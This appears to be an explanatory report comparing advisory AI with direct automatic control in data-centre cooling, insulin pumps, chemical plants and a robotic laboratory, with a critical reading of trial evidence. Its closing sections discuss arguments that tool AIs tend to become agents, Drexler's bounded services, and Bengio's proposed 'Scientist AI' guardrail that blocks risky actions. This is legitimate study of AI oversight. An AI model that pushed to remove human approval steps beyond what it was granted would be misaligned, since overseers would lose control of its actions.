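The savings from advice and direct control are hard to compare, mainly because they may be measured against different baselines. Suppose a site used 100 units of energy for cooling before it had any software, and advice cut this to 60. A 30 per cent saving from direct control would leave 70 units if measured against the original 100, which is worse than advice, but 42 if measured against the advisory period, which is much better. Gamble and Gao don't say whether operators were following recommendations during the baseline period, so the published figures don't even show which method saved more.

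Operators may also carry out every recommendation on a test day, when someone is measuring the result, but skip some when they are busy during the rest of the year. The 40 per cent is therefore closer to what advice can save when people follow it fully. The operators complained about the labour, not the quality of the advice, which suggests that following it fully was hard to keep up. Their complaint is better evidence for direct control than either percentage.

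### Two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later made a much more careful comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested a similar algorithm at a university campus and at a building containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The building-management company Trane already ran both cooling plants with hand-written rules.

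The learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's results would not reflect the state the other had left behind. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by how often each combination occurred. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the rules at the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building, and kept within the building managers' limits about as often.

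At each five-minute step, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use, along with 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller dropped the combinations that seemed likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest value of

μ + α·σ

Occasionally the controller explored, favouring combinations with a low value of μ − α·σ, where μ is the average prediction of energy use, σ is how much the networks disagree, and α sets the weight given to disagreement. Suppose α is 1, combination A is predicted to use 100 kilowatts with a disagreement of 2, and combination B is predicted to use 101 with a disagreement of 8. The controller would normally choose A, but when exploring it would favour B, because B might turn out to be much better and the result would be more informative.

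Exploration mattered because the existing records showed little about how changing the settings affected energy use. The old rules always chose the same settings in the same conditions, like the rule u = x in the cooling example. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone, which gave good scores on the records but was useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much from the rules.

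The team could not test how much this decision helped, because trying each version for long enough would have taken more time than the experiment allowed. The savings grew over time, but the team lists software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons, along with better data. The controller saved most when the outdoor temperature and the load were low, perhaps because equipment running near full capacity leaves it few choices.

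The trial measures the benefit of replacing one automatic controller with another, not of moving from advice to control, because Trane's rules were also a closed loop. That benefit was probably smaller than it would be elsewhere, since engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the sites.

Running the plant without an operator choosing the settings also took a great deal of human work. The facility managers could tell whether a given situation was acceptable but had never needed to write down every condition. The final list had 59 limits on actions as well as the 24 on measurements. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action until engineers found the conflict. People also wrote the rule for how many chillers to run, because changing that number committed the plant for two hours and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

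Researchers disagree about whether to call Google's earlier data-centre system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the control of the two buildings as reinforcement learning, but does not count the data centres without a public primary source showing that they qualify. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own core algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. Both systems predict the results of many actions and pick the best, as model predictive control also does, so readers can learn little from the label about what the software did.

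### Cooling results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since published savings from other production sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which a controller that learned from existing records cut energy use in a working data centre by 14 to 21 per cent. This is some evidence that a controller does not have to learn from its own experiments, though records from a site with more varied operation may be more useful than those produced under Trane's fixed rules. The 2026 paper also repeats a criticism by Lazic and colleagues that the 40 per cent claim lacked peer review and reproducibility.

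The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Many results still come from simulation. For example, Penn State software that adjusts cooling to the weather and electricity prices has run on a simulated site in Houston, according to Tomorrow's World Today.

Cooling AI hardware requires faster control, because thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds when a large training job starts. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control for data centres, says conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late. Its software instead reads the racks' power draw and sends new setpoints to the cooling unit in less than ten seconds. Phaidra says this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned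 conventional controllers in tests on live clusters, including one at the cloud company CoreWeave.

These are company figures from a press release, which doesn't give the number of tests or any measured energy saving. The new controller also has both a learning algorithm and a power measurement that the old one lacked, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In the cooling example, if the room is on target under the rule u = 0.6 + x and the load jumps from 0.3 to 1.5, the room climbs to 1.2 degrees above target at the next reading and eventually settles at 2.0 degrees above. With a power meter and the fixed rule u = 2d, the valve opens to 3 at once and the room stays on target. Much of Phaidra's improvement might therefore come from the extra measurement, and a conventional controller with the same power data would be a fairer comparison.

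No operator could have carried out advice at this speed. Here the software replaced an older automatic loop, so no operator went from making the decisions to supervising the software.

### Insulin: software that advises

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can make them lose consciousness within hours. Many now wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Trials usually report *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

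An insulin pump needs settings, such as how much insulin to give per hour and per gram of carbohydrate, which doctors normally adjust at occasional appointments. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could advise on these settings as well as doctors do. The six-month trial randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 to receive advice from the software or from doctors. The software group spent about 50 per cent of the time with glucose in the target range and the doctors' group about 52 per cent, close enough to meet the trial's standard for the software being no worse. The software group also had fewer severe adverse events.

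*Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a systematic review, notes that the developers have not fully disclosed the algorithm and that the trial covered only one device setting. The trial compared two sources of advice, so it can't show what would have happened if the software had changed the settings itself, or if the pump had adjusted the dose between changes.

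Advice has also worked for people who inject insulin by hand. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a 2025 trial, 84 people with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes received either weekly dose recommendations from an app or a dose calculator that didn't adapt. HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over two to three months, fell from 8.6 to 8.1 per cent with the app and from 8.6 to 8.5 per cent with the calculator, an estimated benefit of 0.40 points. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, software that advised on doses did no worse than senior specialists.

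Advice can help only if people accept it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of a calculator that adapted its mealtime insulin doses to the user's past results. Users accepted 78.7 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 93.5 per cent for a calculator that didn't adapt, and their glucose control was no better than with the non-adaptive calculator. The reviewers suspect that distrust reduced the benefit. Users may also have been right to reject some of the doses, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody took the rejected doses.

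### Insulin: handing over the dose

A *hybrid closed loop* reads the glucose sensor and automatically adjusts the flow of insulin every five to ten minutes, including at night, based on the current or predicted glucose level. The user still enters each meal, normally as grams of carbohydrate, and confirms a dose for it.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared one such system, Control-IQ, with a sensor and pump that the user controlled. All 168 participants, aged 14 or over, completed the trial. According to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the closed loop and stayed at 59 per cent without it, a difference of about 2.4 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent less time with dangerously low glucose than the control group.

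Later trials had similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 analysis of seven randomised trials, reports an average benefit of 11.75 percentage points, similar by day and night. It found no significant reduction in low glucose during the day.

Both groups in Brown's trial could see their glucose readings, so the gain came from letting software choose and deliver the small adjustments. The trial had no group in which the software recommended each adjustment and the user carried it out. Such a group would be hard to recruit, since users would receive a recommendation every five minutes, or 288 a day, about a third of them while asleep.

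### Insulin: removing the meal announcement

The next step is to stop announcing meals. An announcement gives the controller information before the sensor can detect a change, as a heat-load forecast does in the cooling example. Without it, the controller can respond only after glucose rises, and the insulin it then delivers acts slowly.

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect unannounced meals. Some look for a rapid rise in glucose, while others use neural networks or compare glucose readings with a model of the body. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. The median algorithm detected 88 per cent of meals, and 93 per cent of its detections were real meals. At these rates, an algorithm would miss a meal about every three days and falsely detect one about every five days for someone who eats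 three meals a day. A false detection is more dangerous than a missed meal because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Much of this evidence comes from simulated patients.

The best test so far is the CLOSE IT trial, which Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*. Adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source system for 12 weeks while announcing their meals. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend another 12 weeks either announcing meals or not. Everyone kept the same kind of system, so the trial changed only one human task, announcing meals.

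*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a trial in which time in range was 66 per cent for people who had stopped announcing meals and 69 per cent for those who continued. After adjustment, those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about half an hour a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. This met the trial's criterion for being no worse, although the lower end of the interval would mean losing an hour and a half a day. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

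A smaller study, Pancreas4ALL, compared three modes of the same system in 16 adolescents at a residential camp. They spent three days in each mode, entering exact carbohydrates, describing meals roughly or announcing nothing. Average time in range ranged from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent across the modes, but the study was too small and short to detect modest differences, and conditions at a camp are easier to control than those in ordinary life.

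| Task | Comparison | Time in range |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pump settings | Software's advice against doctors' advice | About 50% against 52% |
| Adjusting insulin through the day and night | Control-IQ against a pump the user controlled | 10 points better |
| Announcing meals | The same open-source system without and with announcements | 2.2 points worse, but possibly no different |

The results differ because the person contributes something different at each step. Handing over small overnight adjustments helped a great deal because software can make them all night while the user sleeps. When users stop announcing meals, however, the controller loses advance notice that the sensor can't provide. The potential benefit is mainly to the user, who no longer has to count carbohydrates several times a day.

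Users who don't have to announce meals must still deal with exercise, changes in how the body responds to insulin, and equipment failures, according to Lal and colleagues. They say that only open-source systems can be used without meal announcements outside trials, because regulators have not cleared any commercial system for this. One of the review's authors is affiliated with OpenAPS, the project behind the algorithm, which is a reason to wait for independent results as well.

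MedTech Dive reports that 24 people with type 2 diabetes spent 24 per cent more time in their target glucose range with a system from the manufacturer Insulet than with injections, without having to do anything at mealtimes. Insulet supplied the figures, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the pump, automatic dosing and not having to announce meals. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger planned trial, which aims to follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks.

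### How much of this is machine learning?

The strongest evidence for handing over control comes from software that mostly doesn't learn the way the cooling controllers do. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of the approved insulin systems, reports that they usually use model predictive control, rules that respond to the size and history of the error, or fuzzy logic, which blends several written rules. CamAPS HX, the system in the planned trial, also uses model predictive control and works without meal announcements, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. The open-source system in the CLOSE IT trial uses formulas with many adjustable settings.

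Machine learning is more common in the advisers and in experimental meal detectors than in pump controllers. In the trials above, the software that developers describe as AI gave advice, while much simpler software controlled the pump. The benefit of closing the loop therefore came from measuring and acting every few minutes. These trials provide little evidence on whether a neural network would control the pump better or how it would behave in unusual conditions.

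### Process plants

Most control loops in chemical plants have been automatic since the days of Port Arthur, but operators still handle some that conventional controllers manage badly. The Japanese company Yokogawa developed a reinforcement-learning method called FKDPP for such cases. In early 2022, FKDPP controlled part of a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant in Japan then owned by JSR. Experienced staff had previously adjusted the valves by hand because the task required balancing product quality, liquid levels and the use of waste heat. Yokogawa and the plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023 and reported that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

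This figure comes closer than the cooling trials to measuring the effect of software taking over from a person, because it compares software with manual operation. But it is a before-and-after figure from the supplier and its customer. It doesn't separate the effect of better settings from that of more frequent adjustment, and the operators had no software advising them beforehand.

Yokogawa has since installed several such agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit that removes acidic gases by absorbing them in an amine solution, then uses steam to drive them out. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that, in preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. It doesn't state the baseline, the length of the test or whether the gas entering the unit was similar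 in both periods.

According to the article, the agents work without a predefined model and can adapt to situations that were not in their training. But Yokogawa's engineers built a detailed simulator of the plant and trained the agents in it, and that simulator is a model, even if the agents don't use it while running. The article offers no evidence that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training. After training, the engineers introduced the agents one subsection at a time, which resembles Phister's procedure of connecting the computer's outputs one by one, and left the plant's existing control system and interlocks in place.

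### A laboratory

Laboratories also use advisory software, which suggests the next experiment for a scientist to carry out. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots made and measured them. The results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The companies reported that the best one cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 per cent compared with the previous best published result.

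People chose the goal, prepared and handled the reagents, and improved the laboratory protocols along the way. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design before the robots ran it.

The result concerns one protein and one production method, and the companies reported it themselves. The experiment had no comparison group of scientists choosing mixtures for the same robots, so it can't separate the effect of the model's choices from the effect of being able to test 36,000 mixtures. A failed mixture also wastes only a few drops of liquid, whereas each experiment in a gas plant or on a patient has to be safe as well as informative.

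### Do tools turn into agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will tend to lose out to systems that act. Having a human read and carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so competition favours removing that step. He also argued that systems that act learn better because they can choose what to try and see the result, while a tool is limited to the data it receives.

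The cases support the claim about speed and effort well. Google's operators asked for direct control because following the advice was too much work. Nobody could carry out 288 insulin adjustments a day, and an operator who takes several minutes would be too slow for a cooling controller that responds within ten seconds. Users pushed for direct control in at least two cases, Google's and insulin delivery, where people with diabetes and their families built the first open-source systems years before companies sold any.

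Speed matters less when a decision can wait. The app that recommended insulin doses once a week gave people a week to act on them, and it reduced HbA1c by 0.40 points. The average reduction across the seven Control-IQ trials was 0.38. These figures come from different patients and comparisons, so they don't show that weekly advice is as good as a closed loop, but the app's result does show that advice can produce a worthwhile benefit. The app's users injected by hand, so there was no pump for the software to control. Buying an actuator, or persuading someone to wear one, can be a larger obstacle than removing the human step.

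Branwen's claim about data has narrower support. Luo and colleagues preferred a small amount of data generated by their controller to ten times as much generated by fixed rules. At Google, Lazic and colleagues got a better model from three hours of deliberate exploration than from a week of ordinary records. But Yokogawa's agents learned mainly in a simulator, and the approved insulin systems rely little on experiments on their users. Evans and Gao's advisory system learned from historical records alone, and these were good enough for that purpose if its reported 40 per cent saving is roughly right.

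The advantage in the data also comes from varying the action, which doesn't strictly require removing the person. An advisory system could recommend slightly different settings each hour and learn from the results when operators applied them. But the operators would probably object to extra work for the sake of an experiment, so in practice the second advantage depends largely on the first.

Published cases are also likely to favour Branwen's prediction, because companies announce a move to direct control when it works and have less reason to publicise a system they switched back to advice. Two examples from earlier sections count against the prediction. International Paper's staff often ran processes by hand despite having a computer, and AVEVA expects industrial AI to remain mostly advisory.

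### The case for bounded systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a defined task and limited resources, rather than a single agent pursuing broad goals of its own. On this view, people could get most of the economic benefit of advanced AI without building such an agent.

Every controller in this section fits that description. The insulin systems only deliver insulin, and Luo and colleagues' software could change just 12 kinds of setting, within limits that people had written. Direct control evidently didn't require general-purpose agents. Competition between cooling controllers rewards energy savings rather than wider aims. GPT-5 is a more general model, but in Ginkgo's laboratory it had one goal and a restricted set of experiments.

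Drexler's services can act, however, so these cases don't show that systems that don't act will remain competitive. Branwen and Drexler could both be right about these cases, since a cooling adviser can become a controller and still control only cooling. They disagree more sharply about systems that plan across many tasks, where a narrow service might need a person to coordinate it with others and an agent would not. The cooling and insulin cases provide almost no evidence about such systems.

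The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a stronger proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with calibrated probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions in the world. They hope it could speed up research and act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

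It is a research proposal, and none of these cases tests it directly. The data problem is the most relevant, because Luo and colleagues' networks learned to ignore the settings when they were trained only on data from a controller that never varied them. A system that explains the world from observations could run into the same problem, although it could detect that two explanations fit equally well and propose an experiment to distinguish them. A person would then have to run it, with the delay and effort that Branwen's argument predicts.

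As a guardrail, such a system would avoid the delay of waiting for a person to act, but it would also become part of a closed loop. If its estimate automatically blocks a valve command, its errors affect the room, just as a safety filter's do. It would still have no aim of its own, which is the property Bengio and colleagues care about most, but a wrong probability could allow a leak or stop the cooling.

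The approve-or-reject system described earlier is a less ambitious option. At Google, it would have removed most of the work of carrying out recommendations, but not the supervision, which operators also complained about. When a decision is made only once a day or once a week, however, approving it takes little time, so letting the system act without approval would save little.
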